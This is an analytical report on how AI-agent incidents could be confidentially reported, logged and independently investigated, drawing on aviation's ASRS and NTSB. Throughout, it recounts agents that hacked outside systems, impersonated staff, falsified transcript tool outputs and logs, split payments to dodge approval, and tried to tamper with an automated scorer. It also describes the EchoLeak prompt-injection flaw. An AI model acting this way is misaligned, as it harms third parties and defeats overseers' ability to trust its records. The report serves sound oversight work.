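Suppose a captain misreads a clearance, descends 1,000 feet too low and corrects the mistake before any other aircraft comes near. She files a report online or on paper, saying what happened and why she thinks it did. Her name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form.

An analyst at NASA reads the report and may ask her for more detail. According to the flight-training site Boldmethod, the staff then remove whatever could identify her, return the strip to her as proof that she filed, and destroy the original and any electronic copies. After that, NASA should have nothing that connects her with the report.

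If the analyst sees a danger to other flights, such as a badly worded chart, NASA alerts those who can correct it. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* explains that the de-identified account can go into a public database, which researchers, the FAA and accident investigators use. Each entry is one person's account, which NASA does not verify.

NASA can't order anybody to act on an alert, and it doesn't check whether they have. Connell defends this restraint, arguing that even a subtle appearance of bias would make people less willing to report. But a known hazard can persist if the recipient of the alert does nothing. Still, in an interview with the business-aviation association NBAA (2012), Connell credited ASRS reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight.

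ASRS has collected over 2 million reports. It received about 38,000 a year when Connell described it in the early 2000s and more than 60,000 a year by 2012. The millionth report arrived in March 2012, and reports have averaged at least 68,000 a year since then. NASA's page gives a figure of "hundreds of thousands" of reports annually, which is hard to reconcile with the total unless reporting has risen steeply in recent years.

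The number of reports can change without any change in danger. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a separate reporting programme for staff of aviation companies, and its monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June (AIN, 2025). The foundation suggested that seasonal effects or better safety might explain the fall, but also that employees might have reported less. An AI exchange would have the same difficulty interpreting any rise or fall in its count.

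### What the reporter gets

An FAA regulation bars the agency from using a report made to NASA, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action. The only exceptions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* are accidents and criminal offences, which the programme excludes.

The FAA may still learn of the captain's mistake from another source, such as a radar recording. It can then waive the penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence. NASA (2021) adds that she must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it, and that the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The returned strip proves when she filed. Pilots often file to get this waiver, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, so the system does not depend only on public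 spirit.

Under the exclusions, a pilot can't crash an aircraft, or break a rule on purpose, and then file a report to escape the consequences. Within those limits, ASRS seems to have kept reports confidential. Connell told NBAA in 2012 that it had never violated confidentiality in a million reports.

Hospitals also needed to keep safety reports out of lawsuits. In 2000 NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed to build a version of ASRS for the department's hospitals. Connell credits part of its success to a federal law that protects the department's safety data from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The FAA can only make promises about its own conduct, and a hospital also has to consider that patients may sue. AI companies are more like hospitals than the FAA in this respect, since they also have to consider lawsuits.

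### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, released a draft of *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) for public comment on 4 August 2026, the day AISI published its account of the July incident. The draft describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) that would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, analyse them, notify affected organisations and publish recommendations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote most of the draft.

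They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which began on 27 July with about two dozen members and had over 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its members include Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Visa, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, although the best-known incidents involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When Tech.eu asked about OpenAI's absence for *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for the foundation to vet them, but did not say that OpenAI was one of them.

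Under the draft, members would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- went on probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* says the companies would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so an agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse its operator from reporting. This rule is sensible, given that Anthropic had to revise its first account of what its models believed.

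Members would preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its record of actions and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. The draft sets several deadlines:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| Within 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| Within four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
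| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| Within 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour deadline, and Axios reported the others. If the deadlines run from discovery, they would have changed little in two of the summer's main cases. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, so its confidential report would have been due on 3 August, and AISI went public on 4 August. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. The deadlines would matter more for incidents that a company could otherwise keep to itself.

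SAFE's triggers would also miss some of the year's anomalous behaviour. They wouldn't cover the false tip an agent sent to the Philadelphia police, because the agent used a public web form and didn't break into anything. The malicious code change in AISI's case might not count either, although the agent's brief access to a stranger's isolated environment probably would. A trigger for deceiving people outside the test would cover both the false tip and the code change.

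Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The draft calls for independent governance so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. The same process would apply to open and proprietary systems. The results could include reusable tests and detection rules as well as written advice.

SAFE does not seem to have moved beyond a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in early September. Tech.eu reported in October that the Linux Foundation was now running the alliance. The software company GitLab announced on 19 October that it had joined. Its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), describes GitLab's open tools but does not mention SAFE.

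### ASRS and SAFE compared

| Feature | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics | Organisations, including developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers and researchers |
| Obligation | None | Members agree to report listed events |
| Recipient | NASA, which cannot punish reporters | SAFE, under independent governance still to be set up |
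| Evidence | The reporter's own account, unverified | Instructions, action records, tool calls, permissions and credentials |
| Identity | NASA removes it and destroys the original | De-identification is an aim |
| Legal protection | FAA cannot use the report and may waive the penalty | None when proposed |
| Serious harm | Excluded | Included |
| Role of government | FAA funds it and NASA runs it | Observer |
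| Follow-up | NASA does not check repairs | Members give an update within 90 days |

SAFE would improve on ASRS, the system it is modelled on, in two ways. Analysts could check a report against the agent's records, while ASRS has to rely on what people remember and choose to tell. The 90-day update would also show whether the reporting company had fixed anything.

The protection is much weaker, however. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) points out that each part of ASRS removes a particular reason for staying silent. Pilots may fear the regulator, being recognised or being fined, so NASA takes the reports and removes names, and the FAA may waive fines. SAFE's designers are instead relying on the custom in cybersecurity of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but his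 company helped to write the draft, and the developers with the most to report have not joined.

The two systems also differ in how long they keep records. NASA can destroy an original ASRS report once it has extracted the lesson, so nobody can later steal it or demand it in court. SAFE needs detailed records because nobody can understand an agent's behaviour without them, so it has to protect them for many years, including credentials that an attacker would want.

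### When only a few companies could be the source

De-identification works better when more people could have filed the report. Suppose 500,000 people could have filed a particular aviation report, and each detail in it rules out three quarters of the remaining candidates. Five details would still leave nearly 500 candidates. If only 12 developers could have filed an AI report, two such details would normally be enough to identify the one that did.

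The details that make an AI report useful often identify its source. Even without a name, an account of some 1,200 agents exchanging messages through an internal package store would point to one of very few companies. The affected organisation may already know the source, because SAFE requires the member to notify it. Engineers at rival developers could probably recognise a competitor's tools or its model's writing style.

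One remedy is to wait until several organisations have reported the same failure and then publish a combined account. That protects the sources better but leaves others exposed in the meantime, much as TWA's crews were. A rare failure might never get a second report.

It would be faster to publish a precaution without describing the incident behind it. Irregular's incidents, for example, could have led to an immediate notice advising evaluators to check that the names of their fictional companies don't match real internet domains. The notice would not have needed to mention Irregular, its customers or any model. SAFE's plan to publish tests and detection rules suits this approach well. The approach works less well when other developers need the whole sequence of events to understand the failure.

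A broader membership would also make reporters harder to identify, since thousands of companies use agents to write code or process invoices. Developers of the most capable models would remain easy to identify, so SAFE should not promise them anonymity. They need legal protection more than pilots do, because outsiders are more likely to identify them.

### Companies reporting on themselves

A captain can decide on her own to file a report, but a company's report usually needs approval from managers and lawyers, any of whom can delay it or remove the most revealing part. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer dismissed a monitor's alert because she thought the agent was still inside its test environment. She may be willing to explain this to a body like NASA but not to her manager, in which case the company won't know to report it.

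ASRS can also receive several accounts of one event, for instance from a pilot and the controller who gave the instruction. SAFE would often have only the company's account. The company's records provide a check on that account, but the company chooses which records to send. The draft also invites independent researchers to contribute, which offers a second source, and individual employees could be a third.

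Aviation already combines company and national reporting. NASA's *ASRS* describes the Aviation Safety Action Partnership programmes run by airlines, in which the FAA gives pilots limited immunity for reporting to their employer. Reports from these programmes also go to the national system, ASRS. An AI developer could likewise collect reports from its staff and pass copies to an outside body, with a rule that managers may correct technical errors but may not withhold a report.

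Such a channel would differ from a whistleblowing channel. NASA states in its slides that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. In the example above, the engineer describes a mistake without accusing anyone. Employees who suspect a cover-up need another route and stronger protection from retaliation.

Outsiders also need somewhere to report. In AISI's case, members of the public noticed the malicious code without knowing who was running the agent. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a related problem for people who find flaws in AI models. Developers often have several inboxes for different kinds of report, and someone who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models has to file the same report with each company. A shared recipient could forward one report to everyone concerned.

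### Liability

Under the SAFE draft, regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. This is fair to a company whose database an agent has damaged, but it means a plaintiff's lawyers could request the records a developer preserves for SAFE. SC Media's commentary recommends anonymous reports, but anonymity would help least where the source is easy to guess.

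A safe harbour could protect the report but not the underlying records. A law might stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report, or SAFE's analysis of it, as evidence. The original logs would remain available to anyone who already had a right to them. Reporting would then leave neither victims nor the developer worse off. The alliance can't provide this protection itself, since its members have no power over courts or regulators.

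The conditions of ASRS would be hard to apply to AI incidents. One FAA finding disqualifies a pilot from the waiver for five years, which is reasonable for a person who rarely breaks a rule. Applied to a developer with thousands of employees, the same condition would leave all of them without protection after one finding. "Inadvertent" is also difficult to apply when an agent acted without instructions but its operator had knowingly left internet access open. A workable rule would probably depend on what the operator knew and did, and withhold protection from an operator that hid the incident from those affected.

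A penalty waiver would also need agreement from more authorities than in aviation. One regulator can waive a pilot's fine, but several US states, federal agencies and the EU may all take an interest in the same AI incident. If only one of them agrees to waive penalties, a cautious lawyer will still advise against reporting.

US government channels do not automatically keep reports confidential. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note by lawyers, describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies can voluntarily share software vulnerabilities that AI models find. The lawyers advise companies to consider how each such scheme handles liability and confidentiality before joining.

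### Rivals, contracts, investigations and attackers

Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. An incident report might reveal when an unreleased model will be ready, or that a developer has suspended its training. Competitors who exchange such facts risk being accused of coordination. The risk is smaller if an independent body reads the reports and passes on only the safety lessons, so SAFE has a practical reason to settle its governance before it collects any reports. Weatherford accepts that companies will ask whether sharing is in their commercial interest.

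Contracts can stop an evaluator from reporting incidents. The instructions and logs of a test may belong to the developer, or a confidentiality clause may cover them. An evaluator could therefore join SAFE and still be unable to report incidents involving a customer that hadn't joined. The simplest solution is a clause, agreed before testing begins, that allows the evaluator to send a confidential report to a named recipient. Legislation could go further by requiring reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft under which registered evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

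An active investigation may require some secrecy, for example if the police are looking for a person who planted hidden instructions. SAFE's 30-day public report is therefore "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to the draft quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Without a limit, a company could use that exception to postpone publication indefinitely. It would be better to grant extensions for a fixed period and require a new reason each time. The confidential report could normally go ahead on schedule.

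Some details in a report would help attackers. A software maker can often fix an ordinary security flaw before anyone publishes it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agents' failures are often behavioural and may have no patch. A published method for getting an agent past its limits could therefore help attackers for a long time.

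ASRS faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it began receiving more reports about security. Connell writes that a review found these reports extremely sensitive and that they needed different methods of analysis, so NASA proposed a separate system with more extensive protections. An AI exchange could divide its reports in a similar way. If an agent left its sandbox through an unknown software flaw, the exchange could send details of the flaw to a vulnerability clearinghouse, to be held there until the flaw was repaired. Meanwhile, it could tell other developers that the agent had searched for a way out, but not how it got out.

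### Confidential sharing or public disclosure

Confidentiality encourages people to describe their own part in a failure. The Air Charter Safety Foundation says in its review (ACSF, 2026) that crews disclose fuller circumstances, including their own errors, when a report can't lead to enforcement. It also warns that the data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part of SAFE, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails rarely makes the news.

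The incident involving Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI supports the other side. Neely recounts that Trajectory had given its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the website, they twice recognised it as a copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory's public account disclosed an embarrassing gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards.

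Neely argues that each organisation had good reason to be open because it knew the other would publish. That pressure exists only when an outsider knows about the incident and can identify the agent's operator, so it would not apply to a near miss inside a developer's own network. Where it does exist, public disclosure lets outsiders challenge the company's explanation, helps customers decide whether to trust it, and allows researchers who don't belong to an exchange to learn from the case.

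Some information can also pass between the two. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers of advanced models, describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells a government agency about a new capability or early test results. These briefings can start before anyone knows whether an event qualifies for a formal report. They don't replace either channel, because the developer chooses what to say and the public may never learn what was said.

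Aviation keeps reports of close calls confidential and investigates accidents publicly. A comparable arrangement for AI would depend on whether an agent had affected anyone outside the organisation running it. An operator whose agent had done so would notify those affected at once and publish an account under its own name within 30 days. For other incidents, the operator would send a confidential report, and the recipient would publish the lesson without naming the source. SAFE's deadlines already come close to this, but its phrase "when appropriate" gives the company too much discretion over the public account.

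The recipient should also publish figures on its work, such as how many reports it received, how quickly it issued warnings and how many members had completed their repairs. Outsiders could then see whether anyone was acting on the confidential reports, which ASRS's procedures do not check. They could not tell from these figures how often agents misbehave.

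## Keeping records and investigating serious cases

Somebody may later have to check a report against the agent's records, whether the report stays confidential or becomes public. After a serious incident, investigators need to know what the agent did and why, and whether the operator's fix will prevent a repeat. They may be unable to find out if the operator deleted the relevant records or never made them.

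### Working back from causes to records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the possible causes of an incident and then ask what evidence would reveal each of them. They sort the causes into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding.
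- Contextual factors belong to a particular task, such as vague wording, a tool that fails or a web page with a malicious instruction in it.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in handling all this. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses a bad course of action or carries out a good one badly. The researchers apply the term to observable mistakes and don't assume that agents think as people do.

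EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, involved a malicious email, scaffolding that failed to filter it, and an error by the model. Hidden instructions in the email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders could identify the first two causes, but they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those two errors need different fixes, and Microsoft's public advisories didn't include the logs that might have distinguished them.

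The table condenses the researchers' matching of records to causes.

| Record | Causes it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| System prompt; logs of the scaffolding | System |
| System documentation, change logs, training details | System |
| User's instructions; web pages, emails and other outside content | Contextual |
| Each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual |
| Model's written reasoning, answers and actions, with times | All three |
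| Exact model version and settings; access to the model itself | All three, mainly by allowing investigators to rerun the event |

Change logs are probably the easiest of these records to neglect. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Without a list of those changes, an investigator would not know which combinations to test.

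An organisation can leave much of its record out of the report it files. Ezell and colleagues suggest that the report include redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about each tool. The developer would keep the complete logs in case an investigator asked for them.

### Memory, delegation and messages

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what else a record needs when somebody attacks an agent. They think the same description of an agent could also be used for incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents exceeded their limits although nobody had attacked them.

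Many agents store notes that later runs can read. If an attacker plants a false note in March and an agent acts on it in May, the transcript from May will show the agent reading the note but not who wrote it. The operator therefore needs to log every write to memory as well as every read.

When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, the record should show who started the chain and whose account and permissions each agent used for each tool call. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether an agent bypassed an access control or inherited too much access. The record should also include messages between agents, because a system can fail even when every component works as designed.

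Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording an agent's autonomy and tools twice, once as the designers intended them and once as the agent used them. For example, the design may require a clerk to approve every payment, but if the log shows her approving 60 in a minute, the agent was in effect paying on its own. Entries also have to make sense to a reader. A record of a click at certain coordinates on a web page is of little use unless it also shows that the agent pressed "Approve".

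### One record, field by field

Suppose a company lets its invoice agent pay bills below £5,000 without approval. The agent pays a £9,000 invoice as two transfers of £4,500, to an account the supplier has never used. The table gives a record of this event, with suggested retention periods for ordinary runs. The company would keep everything once it suspected an incident.

| Field | Entry | Who may see it | Keep for |
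|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Invoice agent 4.2, exact model version, settings, scaffolding version | Anyone | Life of the model plus 2 years |
| Instructions | Pay all matched invoices by noon; get approval from £5,000 upwards | Investigators; a summary for the public | 12 months |
| Identity and permissions | Started by the finance manager; used its own account; could read two folders and make payments | Investigators; never store a usable password or key | 12 months |
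| Memory | Read a note from an earlier run: "payments under £5,000 go through at once" | Investigators | 12 months after last use |
| Outside content | Supplier's email, 10:02, with new bank details and a request for payment today | Investigators; dangerous to publish if it contains a working attack | 12 months |
| Reasoning and tool calls | 10:09, notes the limit; 10:11, pays £4,500; 10:12, asks a second agent to pay the rest; 10:13, second agent pays £4,500 | Investigators; a timeline for the public | 12 months |
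| Monitor alerts | 10:11, new payee, medium priority | Time of alert for anyone; the exact rule would help others evade it | 12 months |
| Human decisions | 10:40, clerk closes the alert because she knows the supplier | Investigators; job title but no name for the public | 12 months |
| Effects | £9,000 left the account; bank recovered £4,500; company told the supplier at 15:30 | Those affected at once; anyone later | 5 years |

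An investigator could suspect several causes. The email may have come from a fraudster. The company set its limit per payment, not per invoice. The agent had read a note that made small payments look convenient, and its reasoning at 10:09 may show that it meant to avoid the clerk.

Retention periods shorter than twelve months would have destroyed evidence in 2026. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Of the main incidents in 2026, only AISI's and OpenAI's were clearly discovered within 30 days, and the earliest messages between agents at OpenAI were already more than 30 days old by then. The EU's AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, once its postponed rules for those systems apply. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker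 may compromise a system so gradually that nobody recognises it within six months. Six months would also have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, which the company found in August.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle to keeping logs than storage. Logs contain customers' emails and bank details, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting such agreements and keeping logs longer where an agent handles money or accounts. If a message takes up 5 kilobytes, a run as long as AISI's needs about 8.5 megabytes, and a million such runs would need 8.5 terabytes. Screenshots and network recordings take up far more space.

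Records also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, in one case trying to reach internal data. The consequences were limited, but METR holds developers' confidential information, and an investigator with several companies' logs would be a more attractive target. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how someone could attack a company purely to force it to file a report that reveals its secrets. Keeping detailed logs out of the filed report reduces that incentive.

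### Tracing an action to an agent

The supplier and the bank in the example can see the two transfers but not the agent that made them. The company's payment software could add a code to each transfer, with one part identifying the operator and another identifying the run. An outsider would look up the operator in a public register and send the code to that operator. The operator could then find the record of the run without revealing the user's name or instructions to the outsider.

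The software that forwards the agent's requests should add the code, because an agent that conceals its actions might leave it out. If such software had added a code to the false tip to the Philadelphia police, their web server might have stored it even though the agent left the contact fields blank. Codes don't help when an agent works from a stolen account or a stranger's computer, so operators also need a searchable log of the addresses their agents contacted and when. If large developers had kept such logs, Hugging Face could have asked each of them whether its agents had been on Hugging Face's servers in a given hour.

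### Keeping agents from falsifying the record

All of this assumes the log is accurate. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those he and his colleagues had, contained false tool outputs. In one, the displayed command should have printed a word and then paused, but it returned immediately with a different word. All the examples the investigators saw were tests of the technique and were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the investigators didn't see them alter the source of the transcripts.

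A hash chain can expose later edits to a log. For each log entry, software computes a short digital fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody changes an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. The operator regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, so that nobody can secretly rebuild the whole chain.

A hash chain would not have detected the false tool outputs, because they were already false when the software first stored them. An investigator would have to compare the transcript with a separate log from the machine that ran the command. An October 2026 post listed in METR's *Updates* recommends treating the tools that observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

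### How air accident investigators work

A US airliner carries one recorder for flight data and one for cockpit sound, both built to survive a crash, but recordings can still be lost. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and had recorded over the event, so investigators got no cockpit sound from it. Congress then required new airliners to carry cockpit recorders that keep 25 hours.

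The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the accident. It has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975 and neither regulates nor fines airlines, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising itself. It can also legally compel companies to provide evidence.

The board's staff can't be experts on every engine and cockpit, so the board invites organisations with the relevant knowledge to join the investigation as parties. Parties such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union supply technical staff who help collect the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The parties can propose conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members decide the probable cause.

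The board leaves it to the courts to decide who is to blame. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's accident report as evidence, although they can use facts that its investigators collected. The law also prohibits the board from releasing cockpit recordings to the public, but the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. An investigator of AI incidents could treat an agent's full transcript the same way, publishing the passages that support its findings and keeping customers' data private.

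The party system would also suit AI incidents. For AISI's July case, the parties might be AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Each holds evidence the others lack, and their interests differ enough for them to challenge one another's accounts. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face did its own forensic work and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An investigator could compare those actions with the commands in OpenAI's transcripts to look for gaps.

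### Where the comparison fails

Investigators can give an agent the same task again and change one thing at a time, which aviation investigators can't do with a real accident. In the invented case, they could restore the situation at 10:06 and run it 100 times unchanged, 100 times without the note in memory and 100 times without the email's request for payment today. If the agent split the payment in 60 of the unchanged runs, 10 of the runs without the note and 55 of the runs without the request, the note would look like the main influence.

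However, an agent may not behave the same way twice. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Anthropic repeatedly questioned the model from its January incident about the machine it had attacked. The model called the machine a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and a real machine that was still part of the exercise in 21%. An investigator who asked only once might have taken that one answer for the explanation. Rare behaviour requires many replays to detect. If an agent does something in 1% of replays, investigators need about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

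A replay that uses the right model but the wrong settings could also fail to reproduce a serious problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the settings of the public ChatGPT.

A crash is also hard to hide, whereas the public may never hear of an incident involving an AI agent unless the developer or a victim discloses it. Most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. The NTSB can demand such evidence when it investigates a crash, but METR and other outside investigators of AI incidents have had to rely on invitations from developers.

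Investigating causes separately from blame may also be difficult. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent's hacking files a criminal complaint. That may not hold in every country, but engineers who fear prosecution will be less frank with an investigator who can't protect what they say.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

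OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two organisations' 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

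Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood conducted the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice because of limitations in the data.

They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI arranged conversations with staff. *METR DFIR Role*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin that is very critical of METR, says that on their first two visits they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample is useful for studying the attack, but it can't show how many agents took no part in it. The full set on the third visit was therefore a large improvement.

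Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, or less than seven minutes per transcript. They relied heavily on AI models to read the material, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, as quoted by readers on the forum LessWrong, estimates that this used about $400,000 worth of computing at list prices, with the computing provided by OpenAI.

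They also quote a case in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI analyst check the account, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that either analyst was lying, but a reader who saw only the summaries would have been misled.

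A model from another developer might assess such episodes differently, but to use one, OpenAI would have to give a competitor's system access to its confidential transcripts. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid sharing them. Either way, people should read a random sample of transcripts in full to measure the AI analyst's errors.

The investigation still established things that logs of network traffic couldn't have. For example, in their written reasoning, the motive the agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer of their exercise worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The written reasoning is good evidence of what the agents wrote, but somewhat weaker evidence of what caused their behaviour.

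Greenblatt lists several matters that the agreement with OpenAI excluded:

- whether the safeguards had worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation;
- whether its planned repairs would be effective.

Nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, although the agents had used message boards since May and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and couldn't confirm its claims.

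The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. The company could redact the report, but METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed no information important to its conclusions. Some LessWrong readers object that investigators who depend on a company for future access aren't independent, however honest they are. One asks for access like the NTSB's, by law if necessary. The objection is accurate about the arrangement, but without the investigation, the public would have had only the account of the company whose agents carried out the attack. The investigators were also open about what they could not examine.

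### What a fuller investigation would need

In July, before its report, METR set out a more demanding method, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes in two parts. Investigators would first establish the scope and nature of the misbehaviour, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's fixes address it.

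Some of the investigation would require experiments on the training. Investigators could use a language model to search the training data for similar incidents, to see whether the developer had accidentally rewarded them. In an ablation test, the developer would retrain a model without a suspect part of the data, and the investigators would check whether the behaviour persisted. The table compares METR's proposal with its conditions at OpenAI.

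| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | The main model was unavailable, even to OpenAI's own researchers |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of training data; ablation tests if possible | Origins in training were out of scope |
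| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The lack of access to the model is probably the most serious gap. OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. This is an understandable response to a model that has just attacked another company, but it prevented replays that could have distinguished between possible causes. A developer could block ordinary use of such a model and still let investigators run it in a closed environment. METR also accepts that narrower inquiries have a place, because they can give the public basic facts sooner.

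The terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents come closer to the proposal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial period of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. The terms allow METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees to share confidential information with it. If the eight weeks began with the announcement on 9 September, they ended in early November. METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the case as of 23 November, but it doesn't list the Hugging Face report either, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that METR hasn't published one.

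In October, METR published another review of Anthropic's work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither. The reviewers worked only from the Risk Report and could not check it against other evidence, so their review doesn't replace an investigation of the incidents.

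AISI's case has had less outside scrutiny. AISI studied it in depth and Anthropic ran its own replays, but AISI had run the tests and Anthropic had built the model responsible for most of the harmful actions.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Outside investigators usually arrive after the event, when some evidence may already be gone. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer, could be there from the beginning. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic promises such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. With that access, they could secure the logs on the first day and ask for a usable copy of the model before anyone shut it down.

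According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring for a review published in March, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI for a review published in October. Both tests found new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that anyone embedded in a developer should do no other substantial business with it.

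The letter makes a strong case. Paying for the evaluation itself is a familiar problem, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But US law bars those auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, because a firm may go easy on a client that brings it other business. Accenture has a similar reason to avoid a damaging finding about Claude. Faculty's staff wouldn't necessarily soften one, and a large firm can provide engineers that a small non-profit may lack, but outsiders will have more reason to doubt a favourable report.

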